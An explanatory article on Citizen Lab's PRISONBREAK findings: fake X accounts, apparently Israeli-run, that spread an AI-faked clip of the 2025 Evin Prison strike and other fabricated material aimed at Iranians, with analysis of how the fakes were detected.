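# PRISONBREAK: the AI deepfake operation against Iran that Citizen Lab traced to Israel

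## What PRISONBREAK was and when it came to light

PRISONBREAK is the name that Citizen Lab, a research unit at the University of Toronto, gave to a network of more than 50 fake accounts on the social media platform X. The people running the accounts posed as ordinary Iranians, posted AI-generated video among other material, and urged Iranians to rise up and overthrow their government. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025) concluded with high confidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated. The researchers could not conclusively attribute the network, but they judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working under its close supervision, best fitted the evidence.

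The report is older than some accounts of it suggest. It is number 189 in Citizen Lab's series and carries the date 2 October 2025. The web version of *We Say You Want a Revolution* shows 14 October, which cannot be the day it first appeared, since the Pakistani newspaper Dawn covered the findings on 4 October. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1221*, an entry in a public log of harms involving AI, also gives 2 October. (The same entry describes the judgement about Israel as one of "medium confidence". Fittarelli and colleagues used that phrase for something else, the link between the network and one further account.)

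The April 2026 date comes from renewed attention to PRISONBREAK. On 21 April 2026, posts about a separate Israeli project, Generative AI for Good, circulated on X. IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* has a headline about that project but is largely about PRISONBREAK. Readers could easily mistake the two for a single new discovery, although the article gives the correct publication date.

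Citizen Lab, led by Ronald Deibert, is part of the university's Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy. Over about 25 years, it has published more than 180 reports on digital threats to human rights and democracy. Some of that work exposed disinformation by Iran, the country PRISONBREAK targeted. Deibert wrote the PRISONBREAK report with Alberto Fittarelli, Maia Scott, Marcus Michaelsen and one outsider, Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina.

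Linvill first suspected some X accounts because of how they interacted with a video, later found to be AI-generated, of an air strike on a Tehran prison. He and his team identified 37 accounts that posted during the same hours, used X's website rather than the phone app most people use, hid behind stolen pictures and repeated identical strings of hashtags. The accounts dated from 2023, and almost all had stayed silent until January 2025. Linvill passed the set to Citizen Lab, whose researchers extended it to 53. For bulk analysis, they relied on Clemson's licensed access to X data, which few outside researchers now have. Because Clemson and Citizen Lab worked on one investigation from shared data, they do not count as two independent confirmations.

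An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a target population believes or does. On social media it typically works through inauthentic accounts, which misrepresent who runs them. The invented identity behind such an account is called a persona. In this case, the personas included a Tehran resident who had just heard explosions and another whose salary had not arrived. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered video, image or sound that presents an event or person as real.

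Separate evidence is needed to show that a clip is synthetic, that the account sharing it is fake, and who pays for that account. Fake accounts can share genuine footage, and several news outlets shared the deepfake prison video in good faith.

### The Twelve-Day War and the strike on Evin Prison

On 13 June 2025 Israel launched a major air campaign against Iran, striking military sites, nuclear facilities and infrastructure, and killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran answered with ballistic missiles and drones. Israel said it aimed to degrade Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities, but the strikes spread to the oil industry and the national broadcaster, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called on Iranians to stand up against their oppressive regime. This fed speculation that Israel wanted regime change.

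The United States joined on 22 June by bombing three nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired at a US base in Qatar the next day, and a ceasefire took hold on 24 June, the twelfth day of what is usually called the Twelve-Day War. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025) and the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) both date the end to 25 June. The UN report cites estimates of between 1,082 and 1,190 people killed in Iran, 182 to 436 of them civilians. Israel reported 31 dead, 30 of them civilians. The UN investigators could not verify the overall figures for either country. They also recorded that Iran's authorities shut down the internet during the hostilities, so many of the intended readers of posts on X may have been unable to read them at the time.

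The network's most conspicuous move concerned Evin Prison, a compound of about 43 hectares in northern Tehran. Iran's government holds political prisoners there, as well as dual and foreign nationals whom it uses as leverage over other states. Reports of torture and long solitary confinement are frequent. One block, Section 209, belongs to the Intelligence Ministry. Human Rights Watch put the prison's population at over 1,500 at the time of the bombing.

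Israel struck the prison on 23 June, the day before the ceasefire. Human Rights Watch placed the attack between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. Tehran time, during visiting hours, on the basis of satellite imagery, thermal data, early online reports and videos, and informed sources. Its researchers counted eight apparent impact sites, with the caveat that the images were coarse and that clearing work had started within two days. The strikes destroyed the main southern entrance and the visitors' information building next to it. They also damaged the visitation hall, the clinic, the prosecutor's office and several wards. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, confirmed the attack on X at 1:21 p.m., about an hour after it ended. (Anyone checking these dates against CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* will find the strike on 24 June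 and the war in 2023. Both are slips.)

The bombing did happen, but the network faked footage of it, showing a hit on an entrance that really was in ruins by the afternoon.

Iran's judiciary said 80 people were killed. The dead included prisoners, visiting relatives, staff and people who lived nearby. Officials and state media named 41 staff, including 13 young men doing compulsory national service and five social workers. They also named a social worker's five-year-old son, and acknowledged the deaths of five prisoners without naming them. An independent count largely supports the official total. According to the report to the UN Human Rights Council, an organisation that documents civilian casualties confirmed 73 deaths and estimated seven more that it could not confirm. Some of Human Rights Watch's sources believed the true number was higher.

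Three bodies examined whether the attack was lawful and reached different conclusions. In July 2025, Amnesty International called the strikes deliberate and demanded a criminal investigation of them as war crimes. In August, Human Rights Watch said it had found no military target anywhere in the compound and called the attack an "apparent war crime" on the ground that it was indiscriminate. The UN mission went furthest, finding in March 2026 that Israel had committed the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object. The mission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well below what a criminal court would need. Neither the mission nor Human Rights Watch could visit the site, because Iran refuses them entry.

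Israel rejects the charge. *UN Panel Declares Israeli Airstrike On Iran’s Evin Prison a War Crime* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) reports that the Israeli military told the press it had targeted intelligence operations inside the prison, including counter-espionage, and had planned the attack to limit harm to civilians. The military has published no evidence for its claim about the target, and Israel did not answer the UN mission's request for information. Israel's seat was empty when the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, presented the finding in Geneva (Farge, 2026, *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*).

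Israeli officials gave mostly political justifications on the day of the strike. Katz described Evin as an agency of government repression. The military called it a "symbol of oppression for the Iranian people", and Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar tied the strike to a call for liberation while also presenting it as a response to Iranian attacks on civilians. The network's posts that day took the same theme much further, telling Tehran's residents to go to the prison and free the inmates.

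The inmates could not have been freed. The UN mission found that Iranian authorities had ignored pleas to move or release prisoners before the bombing, kept some locked in their cells during it, and then transferred them by force to overcrowded jails elsewhere. Security forces took control of the area that afternoon. The authorities brought prisoners back to Evin in August.

### The protests and the war of 2026

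By the time PRISONBREAK returned to the news, Iran had gone through mass protests and a new air war. Protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025, spread to all 31 provinces and turned into demands for fundamental change. On the evening of 8 January the government cut internet and telephone lines, and its forces killed protesters. The number of dead is still disputed. On 21 January an official body put it at 3,117, including security forces. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) reports that the monitoring group HRANA had confirmed over 6,700 deaths by April and was investigating another 11,744 cases. Israel and the United States began the air war on 28 February 2026. Its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the war also damaged Evin again. Washington and Tehran agreed a two-week ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad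 on 11 and 12 April failed, and on 21 April, the day of the posts about Generative AI for Good, President Donald Trump extended the truce indefinitely. The two governments signed a memorandum in June on ending the war, but fighting resumed in July. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reported talks without a breakthrough in November, and ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that both sides were still exchanging strikes in early December.

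### Earlier operations by Iran and by Israeli firms

Iran also runs influence operations. Fittarelli and colleagues noted that it has aimed them at the Iranian diaspora and international audiences, while censoring the press and the internet at home and intimidating critics abroad into silence. Iran has since added generative AI to these operations. Alimardani, who works on technology and visual evidence at the human rights organisation WITNESS, described an "industrial AI propaganda pipeline" that the Iranian state used to exaggerate its military strength during the 2026 war. Recorded Future (2026) also reported that Iran was rapidly producing AI-generated propaganda. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence and so has a commercial interest in making threats look large, but Alimardani, who has no such interest, reached much the same view.

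By June 2025, Iranians could already take very little public information on trust. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) wrote in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that after decades of official lies, some Iranians assumed their government was inventing or inflating the casualties of the Israeli strikes. Genuine evacuation warnings circulated alongside AI-generated alerts, and people had to guess which were real. This distrust could also hurt the Iranian government when it was telling the truth. After a strike on a school in the city of Minab on 28 February 2026 killed around 170 people by official count, opposition accounts dismissed an authentic photograph of the children's graves as AI-made.

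Most of the known Israeli cases involve private companies. Fittarelli and colleagues acknowledge that relatively little is public about influence operations that the Israeli state runs directly. Journalists and social media platforms had already exposed two Israeli firms, Team Jorge and Archimedes Group, which sold covert influence campaigns to clients around the world and advertised past or present ties to Israeli intelligence. A third firm, STOIC, based in Tel Aviv, came to light in 2024. According to CyberScoop, Meta and OpenAI both tied it to a network of accounts that promoted Israel's position on the Gaza war to Americans and Canadians, apparently on the Israeli government's behalf.

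Governments have a practical reason to hire outside firms for such work. David Agranovich, who was responsible for disrupting these networks at Meta, told CyberScoop that commercial services give their customers sophisticated capabilities "while hiding the client who's behind them". A hired firm and a government unit can look identical from outside, since both would run the accounts from an office, during working hours, to someone's brief. This is why Citizen Lab, in its judgement about PRISONBREAK, names an agency or a contractor without choosing between them.

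## The faked video of the Evin Prison strike

Shortly after noon on 23 June 2025, while Israel was still bombing Evin, @KarNiloufar, the oldest account in the PRISONBREAK network, posted a fake six-second video on X of the prison's main gate blowing apart. The video was grainy and black-and-white, like security camera footage, but someone had made it from an old photograph of the gate, most likely with an AI video generator. Israel's foreign minister posted the same clip about an hour later, and large news organisations ran it as footage of the strike.

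### 23 June by the minute

All times here are Tehran time, which is three and a half hours ahead of UTC, the standard that X uses in its records. Human Rights Watch timed the strikes and the defence minister's confirmation, and Fittarelli and colleagues timed most of the posts. The times 13:05 and 13:10 come from the posts' own serial numbers, because X builds the moment of posting into the number of every post. (Fittarelli and colleagues put the 13:10 post simply at one hour after the clip.)

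| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin. |
| 11:52 | @kavehhhame, a network account, posts about an explosion at Evin. |
| 12:05:43 | @KarNiloufar posts the blast clip. |
| 12:06 | A user outside the network posts what appears to be the first real video of the aftermath on X. |
| 12:09 | @TelAviv_Tehran, an account that openly uses an AI-generated presenter, posts an AI-generated video of the prison on fire. A network account claims to have heard the explosions. |
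| 12:18 | The strikes end. |
| 12:33 | Another network account claims to have heard the explosions. |
| 12:36 | The network starts telling people in Tehran to go to Evin and free the prisoners. |
| 13:05 | @KarNiloufar posts an edited video with the same appeal. |
| 13:10 | Foreign Minister Sa'ar posts the blast clip. |
| 13:21 | Defence Minister Katz confirms the attack on X. |

Bombs had been falling for 35 minutes when the network first mentioned Evin, at 11:52, and for 48 minutes when the blast clip was posted. The hour that Human Rights Watch gives is for the whole attack, which hit buildings hundreds of metres apart, so it does not show when a bomb hit the main gate. The clip may therefore have been posted before the strike it supposedly shows, or well after it. It was posted a minute before the first real video that Fittarelli and colleagues could find on X.

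The New York Times' *Israel and Iran Usher In New Era of Psychological Warfare* (2025) reports that posts in Persian foreshadowed the attack and urged Iranians to free the prisoners "in the hours before" the bombing. That would be strong evidence of foreknowledge, but the article gives no times or account names for the posts. Fittarelli and colleagues, who published almost three months later and had Clemson's data, list nothing about Evin before 11:52 and date the first appeals to free the prisoners to 12:36. Perhaps the earlier posts came from accounts outside the network. Or somebody may have mistaken UTC for local time. An appeal sent at 12:36 in Tehran carries the UTC time 09:06, which would be two hours before the first bomb if it were Tehran time. Unless the earlier posts are produced, 11:52 remains the earliest documented time.

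It is also unclear whether @KarNiloufar published the clip first. Taouk and Hair (2025), of the Australian broadcaster ABC, report that GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, traced the earliest version to a channel on the messaging app Telegram called "Iran Human Rights Society". The channel's message read "Now is the time to help the prisoners". Fittarelli and colleagues treat @KarNiloufar as the original sharer and do not mention the channel. Linvill told The New York Times that the clip appeared almost immediately on X and Telegram, then spread through the fake accounts. None of these sources gives a time for the Telegram post. If that post came first, the network's operators may have made the clip and posted it there themselves, or they may have reused a clip that someone else made.

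The accounts urged people to march on the prison and assured them that "the attack will end now" and "the area is safe". No march followed. The bombing had stopped when these posts appeared, but the area was still dangerous for anyone who went. According to Human Rights Watch, Iran's police announced the next day that a bomb squad had disposed of two undetonated "missiles" on the prison grounds. Two political prisoners, Abolfazl Ghadiani and Mehdi Mahmoudian, described inmates pulling 15 to 20 bodies out of the rubble by two in the afternoon.

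### What is wrong with the footage

The gate explodes just before the two-second mark. The straight lines of a door then wobble in a way Taouk and Hair found unusual. A label in the top left corner reads "CAMERA 07" in English, although Iran's main language is Persian. Experts who spoke to CBS News for *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* pointed to an incorrect sign above the door and inconsistencies in the explosion.

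The decisive evidence that the video was faked is a photograph. None of the oddities above would prove it alone, because many security systems have English menus, and heavy compression can bend lines and smear lettering in genuine video.

GetReal's team found a picture of the gate online that matches the clip's first frame. *Fact check* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, compared the two in detail. The same tiles are missing on the left side of the entrance, and the same bare shrubs stand in the lower right corner. The photograph shows a wider view, so whoever made the clip would have cropped it. The shrubs matter most because summer pictures of the entrance show dense foliage, as do the photographs that Iranian news agencies took of the damage that week. A camera at the gate on 23 June could not have recorded a winter scene. A fixed security camera is also unlikely to share the exact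 viewpoint of a picture that was already on the internet.

The sources disagree about the age of that picture. GetReal dated it to 2023. DW found it in a May 2023 article by the Persian service of Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, and presumed it came from a January 2023 X post. Taouk and Hair describe the source as an Iranian news website, but their caption credits Voice of America, so they and DW probably mean the same article. Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, say the stills of the gate appeared in a 2021 article.

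Both dates could be correct. News sites reuse pictures of famous buildings for years, and 2023 is only the date of the copies that GetReal and DW found, so the photograph itself may be older. There may also be a mix-up, since DW links to another photograph of the entrance, "presumably from 2021", to show how leafy it looks in summer. That photograph cannot be the source of the clip. In any case, the source picture was online by May 2023, two years before the strike.

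### How a generator makes such a clip

Image-to-video generation turns one still picture into a moving clip. The user uploads the picture and usually types a description of what should happen, such as a bomb hitting the gate. A model trained on a very large number of videos has learned how scenes tend to change from one frame to the next. In the common design, the system keeps the uploaded picture fixed as the starting point and fills the frames after it with random noise. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, adjusting the frames at each step to fit the picture, the description and the neighbouring frames.

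The result is a plausible continuation of the photograph. But the model doesn't represent the gate as a solid object with fixed measurements, so edges that should stay rigid can drift once things start to move. This is a particular problem for lettering, because even small distortions make a sign wrong.

This accounts for most of what the examiners saw. The first frame matches the photograph, including the leafless shrubs, because it is the photograph. The door starts to warp after the explosion. The length also fits, since most generators on the market in mid-2025 made clips of roughly five to ten seconds. Somebody could have used ordinary editing software to remove the colour, add a camera label and lower the quality. DW noted that the poor quality made the clip look like security footage and, together with the loss of colour, hampered reverse image searches, in which a search engine looks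 for copies of a picture. A suspicious editor might have found the original photograph with such a search.

The photograph is better evidence that the video was forged than that AI was used, because an editor could have laid a stock explosion over the same still by hand. Taouk and Hair allowed for this, writing that the video may have been AI-generated or manipulated in some other way. The warping door is good evidence of AI, and the best there is, but the clip is too degraded for it to be conclusive.

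### How sure the examiners were

Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded GetReal, the company that first flagged the clip. He was among the most cautious about it, telling Taouk and Hair that the quality was "too poor for proper analysis using forensics or our models". He had doubts about the video's authenticity and thought it more likely that an image-to-video generator had made it from the old picture. His view therefore rested mainly on the photograph, not on detection software.

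Others used stronger words. DW called the clip "most probably" AI-generated. Alimardani and Gregory called it likely AI-made and said that the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a WITNESS panel of specialists who assess suspect material, had corroborated this. They do not describe the tests. BBC Persian went furthest, flagging the clip as "fabricated" on X late on 25 June. Fittarelli and colleagues cite that verdict and call the video AI-generated without qualification. They list the detection tools and visual checks they used on the network's material in general, but print no result for this clip.

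DW overstated ABC's finding when it wrote that ABC had already concluded that the video was not authentic. ABC had said only that it may have been a fake. The shrubs are strong enough evidence to conclude that the clip does not show the gate of Evin on 23 June 2025. It is likely, but not certain, that the clip was made with AI.

Another video from the same war shows how much depended on finding that photograph. On 15 June Iranian state media circulated a clip of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in northern Tehran, showing a bombed six-storey building, wrecked cars and burst water pipes. Like the Evin clip, it looked like security footage of a real attack. It was a recording of a screen showing the camera's picture, and had no metadata. Nobody had an old photograph of the street to compare with the first frame. Some of the Force's advanced detection tools found evidence of generative AI,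 and its experts pointed to physical inconsistencies, but BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. Alimardani and Gregory, whose own organisation runs the Force, treat the case as unresolved.

### Why newsrooms ran it, and who took it back

The clip would have passed the check that investigators commonly apply first to war footage, which is to compare the buildings in it with maps and street photographs. Taouk and Hair found that Google Street View shows similar details at the entrance. The details are similar because the clip was made from a real photograph of the place.

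The strike was also real, and both governments said so. Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB, released footage of black smoke covering the entrance, which it described as the moment the gate was hit. CNN verified that footage, according to *Packed with politicians, journalists and artists*, an article in the Albanian outlet Alfapress that relayed CNN's report. Taouk and Hair also worked out where a genuine video of smoke was filmed, apparently from north of the prison. At two o'clock that afternoon, an editor therefore had good evidence that a bomb had hit the gate that day, and a clip that seemed to show it happening.

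Sa'ar looked like an excellent source because he was a senior member of the government that had bombed the prison. He posted the clip with the words "We warned Iran time and again: stop targeting civilians!" and ended with "Viva la libertad, carajo!" ("long live freedom, damn it"), a slogan of Argentina's president, Javier Milei. His post came eleven minutes before Katz confirmed the strike on X, so some editors may have got both the fake footage and official word of the strike from Sa'ar's post.

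Sa'ar's post should also have raised the question of how he got the footage. A security camera at the gate of Evin would belong to the prison, and it was not obvious how Israel's foreign minister could have obtained its recording within the hour, short of hacking. Nobody has established where Sa'ar found the clip. It had been on X for 65 minutes when he posted it, so he or his staff could have come across it there. Fittarelli and colleagues noted in October that he had never retracted the post. When CBS News covered the video in the week of the strike, neither the Israeli nor the Iranian authorities had commented on its authenticity.

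News outlets quickly picked up the clip. By 13:46 Tehran time, just over half an hour after Sa'ar's post, the Indian site Lokmat Times was citing "CCTV footage from the scene" in *Israel Blows Up Evin Prison in Tehran in Latest Attack; Visuals Surface* (2025). Alimardani and Gregory name Sky News and the BBC among the outlets that shared the clip immediately.

Within about two days, The New York Times had removed its references to the clip and added a note that the footage "appears to have been digitally manipulated". In July, its article on the information war acknowledged again that the newspaper had first reported the video as real. The BBC and the German broadcaster ARD had also deleted the footage and added disclaimers by 27 June, according to DW. The BBC's own Persian service was calling the clip fabricated at about the same time.

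Not every outlet withdrew the clip. In 2026, The Independent's *Israel strikes Iran’s notorious Evin prison and blows door off its hinges* still introduced Sa'ar's clip with the words "This is the moment". Neither DW nor Alimardani and Gregory mention Sky News withdrawing it.

A bomb really did hit the gate, but the clip also misled people about what kind of strike it was. Alimardani and Gregory observe that it shows a clean, precise strike that blows a door open and does little other damage. The real bomb left a large crater at the ruined visitors' building, where families brought clothing and medicine for prisoners. A witness who reached the entrance right after the strikes told Human Rights Watch that several people were injured and possibly dead. One genuine video of the wrecked entrance went online at 15:01, three hours after the fake.

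### The edited video

@KarNiloufar posted its other Evin video at 13:05, almost exactly an hour after the blast clip and 47 minutes after the last strike. The video combines AI-generated imagery with what looks like real footage of Iranian security officials abusing detainees, and the caption called on Iranians to go to Evin and free the prisoners. Fittarelli and colleagues thought the video looked professionally edited. They took its release so soon after the bombing as a further sign that the operators knew about the attack beforehand, given the editing involved.

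This video drew 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, and other accounts in the network reshared it several times. The network's other calls to march on the prison got very few views and almost no reaction from real users. Readers can easily mistake the 46,000 views for those of the much better-known blast clip, but Fittarelli and colleagues give no view count for @KarNiloufar's post of that clip.

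The edited video is harder to dismiss than the blast clip because it mixes real and generated pictures. An Iranian viewer who spotted the synthetic parts would still have known that guards at Evin abuse prisoners. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a similar mixture in a compilation of supposed Israeli strikes on Iranian bases that users had shared thousands of times. It judged that three of the four clips were probably AI-made and that the fourth appeared to be genuine.

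### What the pictures cannot settle

The missing tiles and bare shrubs do not show whether an Israeli officer, a hired contractor or an exiled activist uploaded the photograph. Image-to-video tools were on sale to the public by June 2025, and anyone could have copied the picture from the web. Some of the pro-Iranian fakes from that war still carried the watermark of the tool used to make them, Google's Veo generator. None of the published examinations of the Evin clip reports such a watermark.

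In the week of the strike, when Linvill had the clip and some suspicious accounts, he told CBS News that it was not clear who was behind the videos. By March 2026, after the longer investigation with Citizen Lab, he was telling NPR Illinois (2026) that "this is exactly the sort of thing that Israel does". His confidence came from the behaviour of the accounts and the timing of their posts, not from the clip itself.

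An Israeli official denied the allegation to NPR, but said that Israel had sent videos of the Evin bombing to Iranian officials to intimidate them, with the message that "you aren't as strong as you think". By that account, Israel did use video of the strike for psychological warfare, but sent it directly to the officials rather than through accounts posing as Iranians on X.

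## What else the network posted: generated, altered and recycled material

The network posted the Evin clip on the eleventh day of the war. It had been posting dubious pictures since the first day and continued through the summer, changing subjects as events in Iran changed. Some of this material was AI-generated. Much of the rest was forged news or other people's footage with a new caption or soundtrack.

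### From the first bombs to the water crisis

On 13 June, as Israel began its air campaign, the accounts shared at least nine posts with pictures of supposed unrest and instability. One showed what looked like a military vehicle on fire, and another showed men described as soldiers on a Tehran rooftop.

Fittarelli and colleagues contradict themselves about these clips. They write in the main text that they could not verify any of the videos and that some were possibly AI-generated, but in a later caption, under a still from a different account's video, they call all nine "likely AI-generated". The discrepancy appears in both the 2 October and 14 October versions. The main text deserves more weight because they discuss the clips there and the caption adds no evidence. CyberScoop also described the material as "of uncertain authenticity". Some of it may well have been genuine, since the two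 examples that Fittarelli and colleagues reproduce were posted at 12:17 and 16:39 Tehran time, when Israel had been hitting military targets for hours and there would have been real burning vehicles to film.

On 15 June the accounts told Iranians to withdraw money from cash machines, accused the government of "stealing our money to escape with its officials", and urged people to revolt. At least two posts carried videos of long bank queues turning into riots. In one video, a person's body blurs and loses its shape, which suggested to Fittarelli and colleagues that the footage was AI-generated. False rumours that a bank is running out of cash can be harmful because they can come true if enough customers believe them and withdraw their money.

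From 20 to 22 June the network promoted an "8 o'clock cry", asking people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening, a form of protest that Iranians had used before. Fittarelli and colleagues counted at least 23 posts and nine videos of people supposedly doing so. The network used the campaign's hashtag again on 23 June, in the first post about explosions at Evin.

After the ceasefire of 24 June, the accounts cast doubt on the truce, told followers to continue the uprising, and complained in character about unpaid salaries. A day later, one of them posted AI-generated images of Khamenei in an ambulance.

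The network then turned to water and electricity shortages. Iran was in a five-year drought, and in July officials warned that Tehran could run out of water within weeks, so the operators were now posting about a real crisis. One post from 30 July quoted Banafsheh Zahraei, a water resources expert, as saying that a major Tehran dam would be empty by the end of September. Another, from 3 August, had a video of officials making off with resources. The video was probably AI-generated, since a wall moves unnaturally as a gate opens. The accounts were still posting about both shortages when Citizen Lab published its findings in October.

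### The singers, the caricatures and the billboard

The most elaborate forgery was a music video. On 13 August somebody opened a YouTube channel called "The War of Life" and uploaded a new version of "Baraye", the Shervin Hajipour song that became an anthem of Iran's "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022–23. The video appears to show Hajipour performing it with the singer Mehdi Yarrahi and the rapper Toomaj Salehi. Network accounts were sharing it on X the next day. Nobody has shown who opened the channel, but it held only the song and a short extract.

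Hajipour's original criticised social and political conditions in Iran. The new lyrics call directly for an uprising, with a chorus that translates roughly as "revolution for life, revolution for hope, revolution for freedom", and mention the water shortage. All three men live in Iran and have been imprisoned for supporting the protests. Salehi was severely tortured in custody and received a death sentence in April 2024, which a higher court later overturned. The fake therefore attributes a call for revolution to men whom the same government could arrest again.

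Salehi's tattoos are the best evidence that the music video was AI-generated, because anyone can compare them with photographs of him. The tattoo on his neck appears twice in one shot, and in another his neck is bare. The video's maker had to join many short generated clips, and the model could draw the same neck differently in each. Crowds also slide along as a single block, and a man who seems to be a second Hajipour walks backwards.

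Other AI material was not meant to look real. The network posted a remake of the bunker scene from the film *Downfall*, with Khamenei in Hitler's place, and a video of Khamenei stealing water from a baby. Another video showed water bottles wired to a timer to resemble a bomb. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI propaganda in Taiwan and India, drew on interviews with 72 people, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants, and distinguished obvious uses of AI from hidden ones. It found that Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade rather than deceive, and often made their use of AI obvious to protect themselves legally and preserve their reputations. By this distinction, the Khamenei caricatures are satire, and the only deception is about who posted them. The ambulance photographs, however, could easily have led a viewer to believe that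 the supreme leader was injured or ill.

The network also mixed AI-generated and real images. On 14 August it shared a video that it said showed a digital billboard in Spain denouncing Iran's water crisis. Somebody had laid AI-generated frames over the front of Cine Callao, a landmark cinema in central Madrid.

### Borrowed protests

The 8 o'clock cry had more posts than any other campaign for which Fittarelli and colleagues give a number, but the faults they found in its videos all point to ordinary editing. Almost all the videos are of poor quality. They show a neighbourhood but never the people shouting, so nearly any footage of rooftops could be paired with nearly any recording of a chant.

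In three cases the accounts simply took a video from somebody else and implied that they had filmed it in their own neighbourhood:

- On 21 June @amirhosstav posted a clip that an unrelated account had shared on 15 June. The operators had cropped it and strengthened the colours, but the roof, the foliage, an antenna and a light all match.
- On 23 June @nnikafaz43 posted a cropped copy of a video that the Persian service of Voice of America had shared on 17 June.
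- The same evening @Eldenminareza reused a clip from 18 June.

The cropping may have been meant to stop people finding the earlier copies. Fittarelli and colleagues could not verify the original videos either, so these clips are not proof that the protests happened as shown.

Two further videos appear to have borrowed soundtracks. On 20 June @Sepideh7895 posted a grainy clip, apparently filmed from another screen, in which the picture repeats several times while the sound continues. The sound seems to be an edited excerpt from the same Voice of America video. In a clip that @feridounazari posted that evening, the chanting stops at nine seconds while the picture continues. Somebody, presumably the person making the clip, speaks at ten seconds, and the chanting returns at twelve. This is much weaker evidence of dubbing than the loop in the first clip, because real chanting also stops and starts.

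The network posted all five videos between 8:49 and 9:02 p.m. Tehran time, according to the posts' serial numbers. On 20 June, one of its calls to join in had gone out at 7:04 p.m. Someone scrolling through X at nine would naturally have taken the videos for footage of that night's protest, though some of the footage was almost a week old.

The recycled clips also weaken Fittarelli and colleagues' conclusion that the operators had probably created the 8 o'clock cry videos themselves. The researchers drew that conclusion because they could not find the videos posted anywhere else. But they did find an earlier copy of @amirhosstav's clip, which belongs to the same three days, so other videos in the set may have sources that nobody has traced.

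### Forged news

On 16 June @KarNiloufar posted a screenshot of a supposed BBC Persian article reporting that 90 members of the regime had fled Iran. The caption claimed that the BBC had deleted the article within five minutes, which gave readers a reason why they could not find it. The BBC told Fittarelli and colleagues that it had never published such an article.

Two fake BBC video bulletins followed. One reviewed the war, emphasised heavy traffic and petrol shortages, and suggested that the regime's allies had deserted it. The other claimed to be a special daily summary of attacks on the regime's "repressive forces" and included the network's own Evin clip. The network posted one on the evening of 25 June, about four hours before the real BBC Persian called the Evin clip fabricated, and the other the next day. The BBC denied making either.

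Two accounts also posted supposed headlines from Afkar News, an Iranian news site, 52 seconds apart on the evening of 23 June. One headline announced the destruction of the Revolutionary Guards' Sarallah command, described as the centre of their machinery of repression in Tehran. The other was a question to Khamenei about why he had been silent. The links led to no article, and Fittarelli and colleagues found no archived copies. The evidence is weaker than for the BBC forgeries, because they report no denial from Afkar News and the site could have deleted the pages. Still, it is hard to imagine an Iranian news site publishing either headline during the war.

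Forging a headline takes no AI. Anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot.

### How Citizen Lab looked for AI

Fittarelli and colleagues looked for familiar AI generation errors in hair, fingers and eye movements, and for distorted figures or crowds that move unnaturally. They checked for repeated images or sound, although a loop is evidence of editing rather than of AI. They also ran material through online detection tools such as Hive and Image Whisperer. Where they explain why they think an item is AI-generated, they point to visible errors. They do not publish the tools' scores, so readers cannot tell how often the results matched the researchers' judgments.

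Hive is a commercial classifier, a program trained on examples of real and generated media to estimate the probability that a file is AI-made. Image Whisperer was built by the Dutch investigator and trainer Henk van Ess. According to its site, it uses AI models to check whether the shadows, reflections and anatomy in a picture make physical sense, compares the file with a database of known fakes, and searches for whoever published the picture first. Version 1.0 came out only in June 2026, so Citizen Lab must have used a trial version. In his description of the project in beSpacific's *Why AI Detection Fails on the Fakes That Matter Most*, van Ess warns that wholly generated pictures are easy to spot but "hybrid fakes slip through". The Madrid billboard is a hybrid of this kind.

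### How far such tests can be trusted

Deepfake detectors learn from past examples. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who works on deepfake detection, told Columbia Journalism Review that they go out of date when their training data lacks the newest kinds of fake.

Detectors did only moderately well in the test closest in time to PRISONBREAK. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested them on 232 political images and 173 political videos that people had shared on social media, none later than September 2025. They measured the chance that a detector would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector from a university or government scored about 75% on images and 74% on video. Paid tools generally did better, but video remained difficult.

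Hive did better with genuine photographs than with doctored ones. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, gave it 15 real news pictures connected with the 2026 Iran war, and it identified all of them as real. They then used AI to change the meaning of each picture, for instance by adding smoke to a nuclear site. Hive caught nine of the 15 altered versions by their count, although they also give its success rate as 73.33%, which would be eleven. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports on more than a dozen detectors and chatbots, most of which missed AI edits to real images and few of which could analyse video.

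Reposting makes detection harder still, because platforms compress uploaded videos and discard the fine detail that holds many traces of AI generation. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) simulated this on 10,000 videos, using compression settings measured on X and five other platforms. One detector's score fell from 93% to roughly the level of guessing within five rounds of compression. None of the 18 detectors tested caught more than 15% of the fakes when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine videos. Camera faults such as hunting autofocus and low-light grain also led some detectors to mistake real videos for generated ones, so a grainy phone video of a Tehran street could easily trigger a false alarm.

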